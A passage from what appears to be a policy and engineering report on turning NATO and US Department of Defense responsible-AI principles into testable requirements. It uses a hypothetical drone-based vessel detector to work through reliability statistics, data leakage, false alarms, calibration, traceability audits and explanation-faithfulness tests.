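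Someone also has to answer for the result. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), describes a grid that assigns people to each item in the American toolkit as responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed. The grid is useful for a large programme, but it can divide responsibility among too many people. For the surveillance system, the command's head of operations could answer for the detection rate, and somebody else should run the test.

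That tester can come from inside or outside the organisation. Blanchard and colleagues note that internal auditors usually have better access to information, while external auditors are more impartial. They also cite a warning from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, that a vendor's refusal to allow outside audits is "a red flag" unless the vendor has a very compelling reason. A buyer should therefore write access for testers into the contract.

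The last step is to decide what happens when a system fails a requirement. The American toolkit labels some questions "GATE", and the department recommends that teams resolve these before moving to the next stage. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* describes stricter gates, which block a system if any measure breaches its threshold and record the values and the signatories. A strict gate makes it hard for a team to argue for an exception at the end of a 24-month programme, but it can also hold back a useful system over a trivial shortfall.

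The command could avoid both problems by listing the permitted responses in advance. It might withhold the detector, restrict its operating conditions, or have a named senior officer accept the shortfall in writing for a fixed period. If the detector fails in haze, for example, the team can raise the minimum visibility from five kilometres to ten, but the detector should then have to pass on fresh recordings. Otherwise the team could keep narrowing the operating conditions to exclude each failure until a poor detector passed.

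### The American toolkit and its change of name

The American toolkit is the most developed published parallel to this procedure. CDAO released it in November 2023, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023). It is based on five principles that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's wording on reliability and governability closely resembles the American text.

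Teams work through six groups of activities, from identifying risks to monitoring the system in use, and can choose from more than 70 linked tools. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes questions about whether every requirement has "benchmarks of success and failure", how the team will measure users' understanding, and whether it has a process for stopping the system. These are the right questions, but the team has to supply every figure. The department promised that later versions would include benchmarks and test metrics for common uses. The process is voluntary, though a team can use the records from it to help show that an autonomous weapon meets the department's rules.

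Between February and August 2026, CDAO renamed this from the Responsible AI Toolkit to the AI Assurance Toolkit and made small changes to its public description. None of these edits changes a question or a gate. "Responsible AI best practices" became "AI assurance best practices". The old description said teams used the toolkit to identify "potential risks and ethical considerations", and the new one mentions only the risks. CDAO also stopped calling it a "Minimum Viable Product", meaning a first version with just enough features to be usable. The description still refers to ethical principles and self-evaluation, and it still closes with a line about "responsible adoption".

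Politics may explain the timing. In its January strategy memo, the Department of War told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, but did not mention the toolkit. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth says that responsible AI now means "objectively truthful" capabilities, used securely and within the law. But the language of assurance is older than the memo. Johnson (2025), then the department's chief of responsible AI, had already presented the toolkit in *Operationalizing AI Assurance* as a way to ensure performance and document an assurance case.

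"Assurance" is arguably the better name for anyone writing requirements, since it implies evidence. The omission of "ethical considerations" could matter more than the name. A team that looks only for risks might consider only risks to its own mission, and not ask how constant surveillance affects the people who fish in the strait.

### The charge of box-ticking

Critics doubt that toolkits of this kind change much. *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK, says that many toolkits rely on paperwork, give a false sense of security through "checkbox compliance", and lack meaningful metrics for success beyond self-assessment. The OECD's catalogue contained 939 such tools in July 2025, and RAi UK saw little evidence that any were widely used.

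Blanchard and colleagues find a similar fault in guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, one of the toolkit's sources. The guidelines include the question "have you clearly defined tasks?" but no criteria for deciding whether a definition is clear.

One reply is that such tools are meant to make people think. RAi UK describes a trial in which delivery managers at Kainos, a software company, used cards with questions about responsible innovation and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. They said the cards helped their teams reflect and make decisions, although finding the time was a problem. This is decent evidence that people like the cards, but the trial did not measure whether the software improved.

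RAi UK also argues that questions become a formality when a team answers them separately from its normal work, and recommends building them into project management with support from senior staff. That would probably help, though teams could still treat the questions as a formality. RAi UK also complains that toolkits rarely prompt teams to consider whether to use AI at all. That criticism doesn't fit the American toolkit, in which the Department of Defense asks teams whether AI would achieve something that another tool could not.

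Another remedy is the assessment proposed in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), carried out by people who had no part in building or deploying the system. It covers both process and outcomes, and its design criteria include evidence that the method is usable and effective. The assessors still need a threshold to judge against.

The critics are right about metrics. As with NATO's planned standard, the Department of Defense could let each project choose its own thresholds, and require the project to give them to an assessor before testing begins. An unsupported "yes" would then be easy to spot.

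### Bad and good requirements for the surveillance system

A bad reliability requirement would be: "The detector shall reliably identify vessels in all weather conditions." No detector can do this in thick fog, and "reliably" gives the tester no figure. A better version would be:

> Within the operating conditions, the detector shall mark at least 95 per cent of vessels longer than 10 metres that come within 5 kilometres of the camera. A tester outside the project shall establish this with 95 per cent confidence, using 2,000 recorded passages that the developer has not seen. The head of operations is accountable for the result. A detector that fails this test shall not enter service.

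Because of the confidence level, 1,900 marks out of 2,000 are no longer quite enough. A companion requirement should limit false flags, perhaps to two per flight hour.

For explainability and traceability, a bad requirement would be: "The system's outputs shall be transparent and understandable to users." It treats the analyst and the investigator as if they needed the same thing. The investigator's version could be:

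> For any minute of flight in the past 12 months, an investigator from outside the project shall be able to retrieve, within one hour, the video, the detector version and settings, the flags, the route changes and the analyst's responses. The tester shall choose 60 minutes of flight at random. If any of these records is incomplete, the system fails and the command shall suspend flights until the supplier repairs the logging. The head of operations is accountable for the result.

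The analyst needs a separate requirement, for example that trained analysts reject at least 80 per cent of wrong flags within ten seconds.

A bad governability requirement would be: "The operator shall be able to disengage the system when appropriate." It has the same gaps as the principle, and it also leaves open who judges what is appropriate. A better one would be:

> When the analyst or the pilot gives the stop command, the drone shall stop acting on the detector's flags within two seconds, hold its height and return to its planned route. If the radio link fails for more than ten seconds, the drone shall end any detour and fly to its recovery point without a command. The tester shall run 200 trials across the operating conditions, 50 of them with the link cut. After a single failure, the drone shall stay on the ground until the supplier has corrected the cause and the tester has repeated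 all the trials. The remote pilot's commander is accountable for the result.

At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers about 55 metres in two seconds. The command might accept that over open water but not near an airport's approach path.

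## Testing reliability

To check the surveillance system against its reliability requirement (95 per cent detection, with 95 per cent confidence), the tester has to choose recordings that represent the strait, keep them apart from the training data, and collect enough of them to support the claim. The command also needs to know how many flags will be false, whether the analyst can trust the scores, and how well the system performs when the camera's view gets worse. NATO has published no method for any of this, so the methods below come from statistics and research on similar detectors.

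### Choosing the recordings

A test result applies only to the kind of traffic and weather that the tester sampled. At 200 crossings a day, the drone could in principle film 2,000 passages in ten days. But ten days in July might include no haze and no waves above a metre, so the result would be a poor guide to January. It is better to pick days at random from a whole year, and then passages at random from those days.

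The tester needs extra recordings of rare conditions, because an average can hide poor performance in them. Suppose the detector marks 970 of 1,000 vessels, or 97 per cent. It could have marked 882 of 900 in clear air (98 per cent) but only 88 of 100 in light haze. Smugglers could use the weather forecast to choose a hazy day. The tester should therefore report results for haze, glare and high waves separately, with a pass mark for each.

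Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, tested 20 ship detectors on pictures from a supply vessel's camera and reported the results by condition. The best detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed ships and false marks, was 71.8 overall but only 65.5 in rain. It scored slightly higher in fog (72.9) than in normal conditions (71.9), possibly because people can label only the ships they can see. The fog pictures contain an average of 2.9 labelled ships each, against 4.0 in normal pictures. If fog hides a distant ship from both the labellers and the detector, the miss isn't counted. The strait's tester therefore needs an independent record of which vessels were there, from radar or a patrol boat rather than from identity signals alone, which small boats often don't broadcast.

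Random sampling also can't represent an opponent who chooses the conditions. In its 2021 strategy, NATO connects the reliability principle to protection against deliberate interference, and suggests security audits to "stress-test" AI. That could mean paying a crew to try to cross the strait undetected, with a repainted hull or the sun directly behind them. The tester should report those trials separately, because they don't measure how well the detector handles ordinary traffic.

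### Keeping the test separate from the training data

Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting a video's frames at random between training and test sets will put near-copies of the detector's training images in the test set. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test sets of every dataset it examined. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a mountain-rescue dataset were exact copies of training images.

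Scores can fall sharply when similar examples are kept from appearing in both the training and test data. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) describes a detector of rubbish in rivers. When pictures were split at random between training and test, its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.970 and its recall (the share of objects it found, or detection rate) was 0.888. When similar pictures were kept together in one set or the other, precision fell to 0.551 and recall to 0.508. *UniqueShip* (2026) reports a similar problem with classifiers that recognise ships by sound. Once no ship appeared in both training and test, a combined measure of precision and recall fell by 13 to 14 points on one dataset and by 61 on another.

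The tester should therefore split training and test data by whole voyages, vessels, days or places. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) recommends holding out entire regions or time periods of vessel imagery, because neighbouring images share the same sea state and traffic. Liang and colleagues kept a frame every one to five seconds and do not describe separating voyages, so their score of 71.8 is probably too high. The same detector scored 46.3 on a mixed set that included pictures from two other collections.

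A detector can still perform well when its training and test data are strictly separated. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) held out whole video sequences for testing, and the detector found about 90 per cent of ships with 95 per cent precision. But every sequence came from the same marina, and the detector sometimes missed vessels in extreme glare and larger vessels that were absent from the training data.

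How much the test data should differ from the training data depends on the claim being tested. If the same ferries cross the strait every day, it is fair to test the detector on ferries that appear in its training data. The command probably cares more about boats that don't appear there, so its test should hold out vessels as well as days.

### How many passages are enough

The simplest case is a test with no failures. A system with failure rate p gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run without failures is unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

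(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The table gives the number of trials needed for several failure rates, and how long it would take to collect them in the strait if the drone filmed every crossing.

| Failure rate the test can support | Trials needed, with no failures | Traffic at 200 vessels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | less than a day |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 1.5 days |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 15 days |
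| One in a million | about 3 million | 41 years |

If n trials produce no failures, they support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. If all 200 trials required for the surveillance system's stop command succeed, the tester can claim a failure rate of at most 1.5 per cent, but the 50 trials with the radio link cut can only support a limit of 5.8 per cent.

A detector will miss some vessels, so the tester needs a version of the bound that allows for misses. The exact lower bound is the detection rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur 5 per cent of the time. If the detector finds 970 of 1,000 vessels, the bound is 95.95 per cent, which supports the claim of 95 per cent.

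Suppose the developer wants to add fog to the operating conditions because the detector marked 38 of 40 vessels in fog. That detection rate is also 95 per cent, but its lower bound is only 85.1 per cent. Even if the detector had marked all 40, the lower bound would have been only 92.8 per cent. With two misses, the tester would need 124 passages in fog to support a claim of 95 per cent.

For the 2,000 passages in the requirement, the pass mark is 1,917. A detector with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would reach it about 4 per cent of the time. A detector with a true rate of 96 per cent, slightly better than required, would still fail about one time in three. To pass 95 times in 100, a detector would need a true rate of about 96.5 per cent. The command should state the pass mark in the contract so that suppliers know how much margin they need.

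The 95 per cent confidence means that a detector below the threshold would pass the test at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that a detector that passed is good enough, because that also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

### What breaks the calculation

The formulas assume that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance, used one version of the detector throughout, sampled from the conditions of use, and labelled every result correctly. They also assume that trials are independent, which is probably the condition that fails most often. If 2,000 passages come from 400 vessels, five passages each, a detector that misses a vessel once will tend to miss it again. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of passages per vessel and r is the correlation between results for the same vessel. With a correlation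 of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 2,000 passages are equivalent to about 667 independent ones.

Venkat and Anjali tested detectors that look for missing people from a drone. One of their 15 test locations contained 1,312 of the 3,091 people, so treating every person as an independent trial would have made the results look much more certain than they were. They instead calculated their margins of error from whole locations rather than single frames.

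Wrong labels can matter as much as a small sample. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) corrected a public dataset of landmine pictures that had missing labels, false labels and misplaced boxes. The corrections raised the scores of one family of detectors by about 15 to 20 points on familiar scenes. In the pictures from a new country, the names of the two mine types were swapped, and fixing that alone added about 25 points.

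### False alarms when targets are rare

Suppose the command is looking only for certain vessels, and one image in 500 contains one. The detector flags 97 per cent of those images and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 images, 200 contain such a vessel, and the detector flags 194 of them. It also flags 1,996 of the remaining 99,800, so only 194 of its 2,190 flags, or about 9 per cent, are correct.

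If half the test images contained a vessel of interest, 98 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A supplier could honestly quote that figure even though ten in 11 flags in the strait would be wrong. To make half the flags there correct, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

The proposed limit of two false flags per flight hour is stricter still. If the system checks one image a second, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate produces about 72 false flags an hour, so meeting the limit requires a rate below 0.06 per cent. The tester therefore needs many hours of video without any vessel of interest. This video is easy to record, but teams can easily leave it out of a test set.

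### A field study of an image classifier

Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, measured both this effect and the further loss between test and field. Their classifier searches satellite radar images of the ocean for internal waves, which travel below the surface, and experts check what it flags. About one image in 20 contains such a wave. An earlier classifier had a precision of 0.794 on a test set in which half the images contained waves, but only 0.192 among the images that experts reviewed in operation.

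For the new classifier, the team divided about 134,000 checked images into a training set, a development set and a sealed test set. They chose the score threshold on the development set, requiring recall of at least 0.80, and opened the sealed set once. Precision was 0.996 with equal numbers of each kind of image and 0.927 at the real rate of one in 20. In a period of live use, which the team had committed in advance to measuring, precision was 0.794 and recall was 0.669.

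The sealed test at the real rate was a much better guide to live performance than the balanced test, but it was still too optimistic, and recall in live use fell well below the minimum. The classifier had also become worse at ranking images with waves above images without them, so Pinelo and colleagues conclude that a badly placed threshold was not the main problem. The sealed set contained new images of sites also in the training data, which may account for part of the gap between the sealed test and live use.

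The command could use the same design, although the numbers from this one study of radar images don't apply to a camera above a strait. It could accept the detector provisionally after tests on recordings, then run it live for a set period with pass marks written down beforehand, while a patrol boat or radar recorded the vessels the detector missed.

### Calibration

The detector's scores are **calibrated** if they match how often its flags are correct, so that about 80 per cent of flags with scores near 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters because the scores determine when the drone takes a detour, and an analyst with a crowded screen will look at the high scores first. To test it, sort the flags into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of flags that were correct. A requirement might allow a difference of at most 0.1 in any band, with at least 200 flags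 per band.

Calibration depends on how common the targets are. If half the test images contain a vessel of interest, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the flag is right. If only one image in 500 contains one, the same score means odds of nine to 499, a probability of less than 2 per cent. A supplier that calibrated on balanced images would therefore give the analyst scores that are far too high when targets are rare.

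A supplier can recalibrate the scores afterwards, but this doesn't improve the detector. Pinelo and colleagues explain that recalibration changes the scores without changing their order. So if the command requires the detector to catch 80 per cent of targets, the same images are above the cut-off as before, including the false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes research in which recalibration made a detector's confidence more accurate in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately in those conditions.

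A system that is well calibrated in ordinary conditions may also become poorly calibrated in unfamiliar ones. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests in which detectors trained on photographs were shown objects in other forms, such as tattoos. One detector's accuracy fell by about 69 per cent, but its measured uncertainty hardly rose. Calibration therefore needs testing in haze and glare as well as in clear air.

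### Degraded and shifted inputs

A tester can darken recordings, or add blur and haze, in measured steps to find where the detector stops working. The score threshold must stay at the value that will be used in service. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a small study from a high school, tested three detectors of people in drone images this way. On one dataset, the detectors lost at most 11 per cent of their detections in simulated rain. In simulated dim dusk, they lost all of their detections on both datasets. In 300 real night images, two of 759 people were detected.

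An analyst can see a mark in the wrong place but can't tell from an empty screen whether the strait is empty or too dark for the detector. Night is outside the surveillance system's operating conditions, but dusk can arrive during a patrol, so the test should establish how much light the detector needs.

Testers can't assume that similar conditions give similar results. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by nearly the same amount, but one detector still found 39 per cent of people in smoke and only 6 per cent in dust. Simulations also don't always predict the effects of real changes. In one comparison of chest X-ray classifiers, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that simulated changes correctly predicted whether real ones would raise or lower performance in 83 per cent of cases. That is accurate enough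 for finding weaknesses, but testers need recordings of real haze to support a claim of 95 per cent detection in haze.

A change of location can affect reliability as much as a change of weather. Lekhak and colleagues compared 35 versions of landmine detectors trained on pictures from Italy. The best scored 0.908 on familiar scenes. On pictures from the United States, the best score was 0.799, and a different detector achieved it, so a buyer who relied on the first ranking would not have chosen the best detector for the American scenes.

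Thresholds also transfer poorly between locations. When Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold at one location and used it at others, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as they had aimed for. They also cite an earlier trial by Manzini and Murphy, whose detector found 84 per cent of people in a benchmark. But on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman, it produced no useful lead and missed members of the search team. A navy that buys a detector tuned in another sea should expect to reset the threshold and repeat the test in its own waters.

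### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Some functions, such as the one that keeps the drone out of an airport's approach path, may need far lower failure rates than the 5 per cent implied by a 95 per cent detection rate. The table's last row shows the difficulty of testing for such low rates, and two papers from 1993 explain why it is hard to avoid. Both papers concern conventional software, but their argument applies equally to a trained network because it depends only on whether the system fails.

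Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't help enough. Extrapolating from the fault records of a real program, they estimated that it would take about 340,000 years to find the last fault that needed removing.

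Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same period again. After a thousand hours without failure, the observer can therefore expect roughly another thousand, but the requirement may be for millions.

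Testers can also draw on what they know about how the developer works and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such evidence counts, but show that it would have to be extremely strong. To arrive at a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, the observer must essentially have believed in that figure beforehand. A good record gives much weaker support. If ten out of ten earlier projects succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the 11th a 92 per cent chance of success.

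The second reply is to add redundancy. If a camera and a radar each miss 5 per cent of vessels, independently of each other, both miss only 0.25 per cent. But suppose one vessel in ten is a low wooden boat, and each sensor independently misses half of these and nothing else. Each still misses 5 per cent of all vessels, but both now miss 2.5 per cent, ten times as many. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern in experiments with separately written programs, which tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A second sensor is still worth having, but the tester has to measure how often both fail together. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot establish independence at extremely low failure rates, because that would take the same impossible amount of testing.

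The third reply, and the most useful for defence buyers, is to claim less and design the surroundings so that a modest claim is enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed anyone to assume a failure probability better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Designers then had to add separate safety mechanisms. For the drone, a simple altitude limit and a geographic boundary, built without any learned component, would mean that the detector's reliability no longer decides whether the drone enters the approach path. (Mathematical proofs about software are another route, with limits of their own.)

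Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stressed that they had never set a universal numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and the money available. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the results depend on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. Three million simulated crossings would provide little evidence of reliability if the simulated haze looked nothing like the real haze. They considered their basic message still valid, and the arithmetic behind it hasn't changed since.

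### Retraining and repeated tests

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a system needs a new run without failures before anyone can trust the repair. Retraining a detector is a bigger change than most repairs because it can alter every weight, and the new version might find more boats in haze but fewer in glare.

A supplier that can test repeatedly is also more likely to pass by luck. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions, each with a true detection rate of exactly 95 per cent, and the tester uses 2,000 fresh recordings every time. Each version has about a 4 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 58 per cent. If the tester reuses the same recordings, the supplier can also learn from each result what to adjust, and the recordings gradually become training data. The tester should log every attempt, and a supplier that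 fails should have to explain what it changed before trying again.

A supplier that retrained every month would need fresh recordings of 24,000 passages a year, about a third of all the strait's traffic. Retraining once or twice a year would be more practical, with old recordings used only for a quick check that a new version hasn't become worse. Approval should depend on recordings that no earlier version has been tested on.

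With these corrections, the test clause of the reliability requirement could read:

> The tester shall draw 2,000 passages at random from days spread over 12 months, with no more than one passage per vessel, and shall exclude any vessel or day that appears in the training data. The detector shall mark at least 1,917 of the 2,000 passages. The tester shall also draw 200 passages for each of three conditions (haze, glare, and waves above 1.5 metres), and the detector shall mark at least 188 in each group. The tester shall use each recording to test only one version of the detector. Any change to the detector's weights or score threshold cancels the result.

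Marking 188 of 200 vessels supports a detection rate of at least 90 per cent in that condition. The detector that averaged 97 per cent but found only 88 per cent of vessels in haze would almost certainly fail this test.

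## Testing traceability and explainability

NATO's third principle combines two properties, and a system can have either one without the other. Traceability means that someone can connect an output to the data, model version, settings and approvals behind it. Explainability means that a particular person can understand why the system produced that output. Suppose the detector in the strait classifies a trawler as a military vessel. The command might be able to trace the result to the exact image, detector version and approving officer, but still not know what made the trawler look military. Or the analyst might have a clear heat map highlighting the trawler's mast, but nobody knows which detector version produced it.

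Traceability is easier to test than explainability because an assessor can check records against facts. To test an explanation, the assessor has to find out what influenced a trained network's output, and then whether a person drew the right conclusions from the explanation.

### NATO's Data Quality Framework

NATO's Data Quality Framework of August 2025 is probably the closest it has come to public guidance on traceability. In its summary of the framework, NATO divides data quality into seven dimensions. An indicator measures a dimension by comparing how the data looks with how it should look. The table summarizes NATO's dimensions and gives invented indicators for the surveillance system.

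| Dimension | Meaning | Possible indicator for the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values represent the real objects well enough | Share of vessel labels that match a patrol boat's record |
| Completeness | All the data that the use requires is there | Share of flags stored with an image, a time and a detector version |
| Consistency | Records do not contradict each other | Share of flags whose time matches the flight log to within a second |
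| Uniqueness | There are no duplicates | Share of images that have a near-copy elsewhere in the collection |
| Timeliness | Values are current | Delay between a flag and its arrival in the archive |
| Validity | Data follows set rules | Share of recorded positions that lie inside the patrol area |
| Granularity | The level of detail, after any rounding | Interval to which labellers rounded vessel lengths |

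Some of these would expose faults that a reliability test can miss. If labellers rounded lengths to the nearest ten metres, they would record both a six-metre boat and a 14-metre boat as ten metres long, and nobody could tell which one the detection requirement covers. A check for uniqueness across training and test images would have caught the copied pictures that Venkat and Anjali found in a mountain-rescue dataset.

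NATO sets no thresholds for data quality. It wants indicators that suit the type of data and the use case, and expects users to choose and benchmark them for their own operations. Its data reference architecture separates intrinsic quality, which does not depend on the use, from extrinsic quality, which depends on what a decision requires. Leaving thresholds to users is sensible, since a position accurate to 50 metres is good enough for finding a vessel but perhaps not for proving which side of a border it was on. But it also means that a supplier could follow the framework with labels that are only 80 per cent accurate, so the command has to write its own thresholds into the contract.

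The framework also covers provenance and lineage. **Provenance** documents where data came from, its history and whether it is authentic. **Lineage** tracks how data moved and changed through different systems. For one training image, the provenance might record that a named patrol aircraft took it on 3 May with a certain camera. The lineage might record that software cropped it, a contractor labelled it, a second person corrected the label, and the team added it to training set 7. If the team later discovers that the contractor labelled every inflatable as driftwood, it can use the lineage to find the affected images and every detector version trained on them.

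NATO wants the metadata that travels with the data to include both kinds of record and scores for the seven dimensions. It also wants the dimensions and indicators to match emerging requirements for responsible AI "through relevant assessments and toolkits". A future NATO questionnaire could therefore ask for some of these indicators by name, but projects can only guess which ones until NATO publishes one.

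NATO overstates the framework's effect when it says on another page that it "ensures" traceability across the Alliance. The framework leaves users to set the indicators and targets. And because it is about data, a project could follow it closely and still keep no record of who approved a detector or what its score threshold was.

### An audit of 60 flags

A direct way to test traceability is to choose past outputs and try to rebuild them. For the surveillance system, the tester draws 60 flags at random from the past 12 months, at most one from any day, and gives an outside investigator the time and position of each. The investigator has one hour per flag to do the following:

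1. Find the original image and the flight record.
2. Identify the detector version and its settings, including the score threshold.
3. Find the approval that put this version into service, with a name and a date.
4. Trace the version back to its training set, and the training set to the sources of its images and labels.
5. Run the stored image through the stored version, and compare the result with the original flag and score.

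The last step, the replay, catches records that are complete but wrong. If the log gives version 4 for a day when the drone was still running version 3, every document will look in order, but the replayed score will probably differ from the original. The tester should set a tolerance beforehand, perhaps 0.01, because the same network can give slightly different scores on different computers. The replay can also fail if the drone archives compressed video while the detector analyses the uncompressed original, and it is better to discover this before an inquiry depends on the replay.

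If the investigator rebuilds all 60 flags, the tester can use the formula for tests without failures to say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 4.9 per cent of flags cannot be rebuilt. One failure would raise this limit to 7.7 per cent. Even without a failure, the limit would allow for nine flags that nobody could rebuild on a day with 190. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require rebuilding 299 flags without a failure, which would take more than seven working weeks at an hour per flag. A script could do the first three steps for every flag in the archive, leaving the investigator more time for the other two.

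Records also tend to disappear together, since a single failed disk can erase a whole day. Drawing at most one flag per day keeps that failure from being counted several times. But if the drone flies every day, a sample of 60 days has a more than 25% chance of missing a fault that lasted one week. The tester should therefore add some flags from the days around each software update, when logging is most likely to break.

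The audit samples flags from the system's log, so it can't catch flags that the system failed to log or vessels that it missed. For this reason, the traceability requirement proposed earlier has the tester sample minutes of flight from the flight log. The command needs the sample of minutes to find gaps in the records and the sample of flags to test the whole chain from a flag back to the training data.

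### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

A command can borrow logging requirements from IEEE 7001-2021, a civilian standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, instead of writing its own. The engineering body IEEE published the standard in March 2022, and it is free to read (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the group that drafted the standard, describes a transparency scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. At each level, the assessor decides only whether a stated property is present.

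The draft's levels for accident investigators build on each other:

- Level 1 is a device that records the surroundings before and during an accident.
- Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the machine's movements.
- Level 3 adds the system's high-level decisions, and the log has to follow an open or industry standard.
- Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions.
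- Level 5 adds tools that help investigators visualise the log.

The surveillance system could reach level 3 fairly easily if its log used a standard format. Level 4 is harder because of the learned component. Suppose the drone leaves its route because the detector gave a vessel a score of 0.42, and a rule sends the drone to look more closely at anything below 0.5. Ordinary code applied that rule, so the log can record exactly why the drone left its route. But the detector computed the score from millions of weights, so the system has no equivalent reason to log for the score itself.

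For users, the draft starts with a manual at level 1 and an interactive version of it at level 2. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?" An assessor can confirm that the function exists by trying it, but this doesn't establish whether its answers are true. The draft also covers honesty, since it defines transparency as the transfer of information that is "honest" and relevant to the causes of what the system did. Testing for honesty requires methods like those described below.

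The standard is easy to misuse in a contract. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so "compliant with IEEE 7001" might only mean that the drone comes with a manual. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare statement misleading. The command should require a level for each group, using the wording of the published standard. In their hospital cleaning robot example, Winfield and colleagues also give reasons for leaving out some of the higher levels, which is good practice because it makes the buyer justify the omission.

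### What counts as an explanation

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explaining AI systems, defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. An assessor who follows this definition has to name the audience before testing, which NATO's principle does not require. The specification describes methods and helps people choose between them, but it does not set a pass mark, so a contract that cites it still needs its own.

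A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 distinguishes a **rationale**, which identifies what affected the system's decision, from a **justification**, which gives information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not it affected the system. "This is a military vessel because it has a gun on the foredeck" is a good justification if the gun is there, even if the detector reacted only to the grey paint. Under the draft, either can count as an explanation, so a requirement should specify which one is needed.

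The draft also defines two properties that a tester can measure. Behavioural accuracy is how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to. Simulatability is whether people can work out the system's output by applying the explanation in their heads.

### Removing what the explanation names

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what caused the output. To test this, the tester changes the parts of the input that the explanation identifies and measures how the output changes. If the heat map shows that the wheelhouse mattered most, covering the wheelhouse should lower the detector's score more than covering another part of the boat.

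The deletion test measures this. The tester ranks the pixels by their importance in the heat map, removes them in that order and records the score at each step. Suppose the score starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 as the tester removes each quarter of the pixels. The area under this curve, found by averaging each pair of neighbouring scores, multiplying each average by 0.25 and adding the results, is about 0.23. If the tester removes pixels in random order instead, the scores might be 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, and the area about 0.54. The smaller area is evidence that the heat map highlights pixels the detector was using. The insertion test, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes it, starts from a blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

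Researchers learned early on that heat maps can't be judged by eye alone. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced "sanity checks" for them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, recounts that heat-map methods could be insensitive to the model's parameters or to the labels. If all the detector's weights are replaced with random numbers, for example, it no longer recognises anything, so a heat map that still outlines the ship reflects the picture rather than the detector. The same case study reports that Hooker and colleagues later removed the features that various methods ranked highest, retrained the models, and found that several methods did about as well as random rankings.

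They retrained the models because damaging a picture also makes it unfamiliar to the model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) explains that without retraining, a fall in the score reflects both how important the missing part was and how unfamiliar the rest now looks. But retraining produces a different network from the one in service, so this approach suits research on explanation methods better than deciding whether to accept a particular detector. Other methods fill the gap with plausible content, though even the shape of the gap can reveal what was there.

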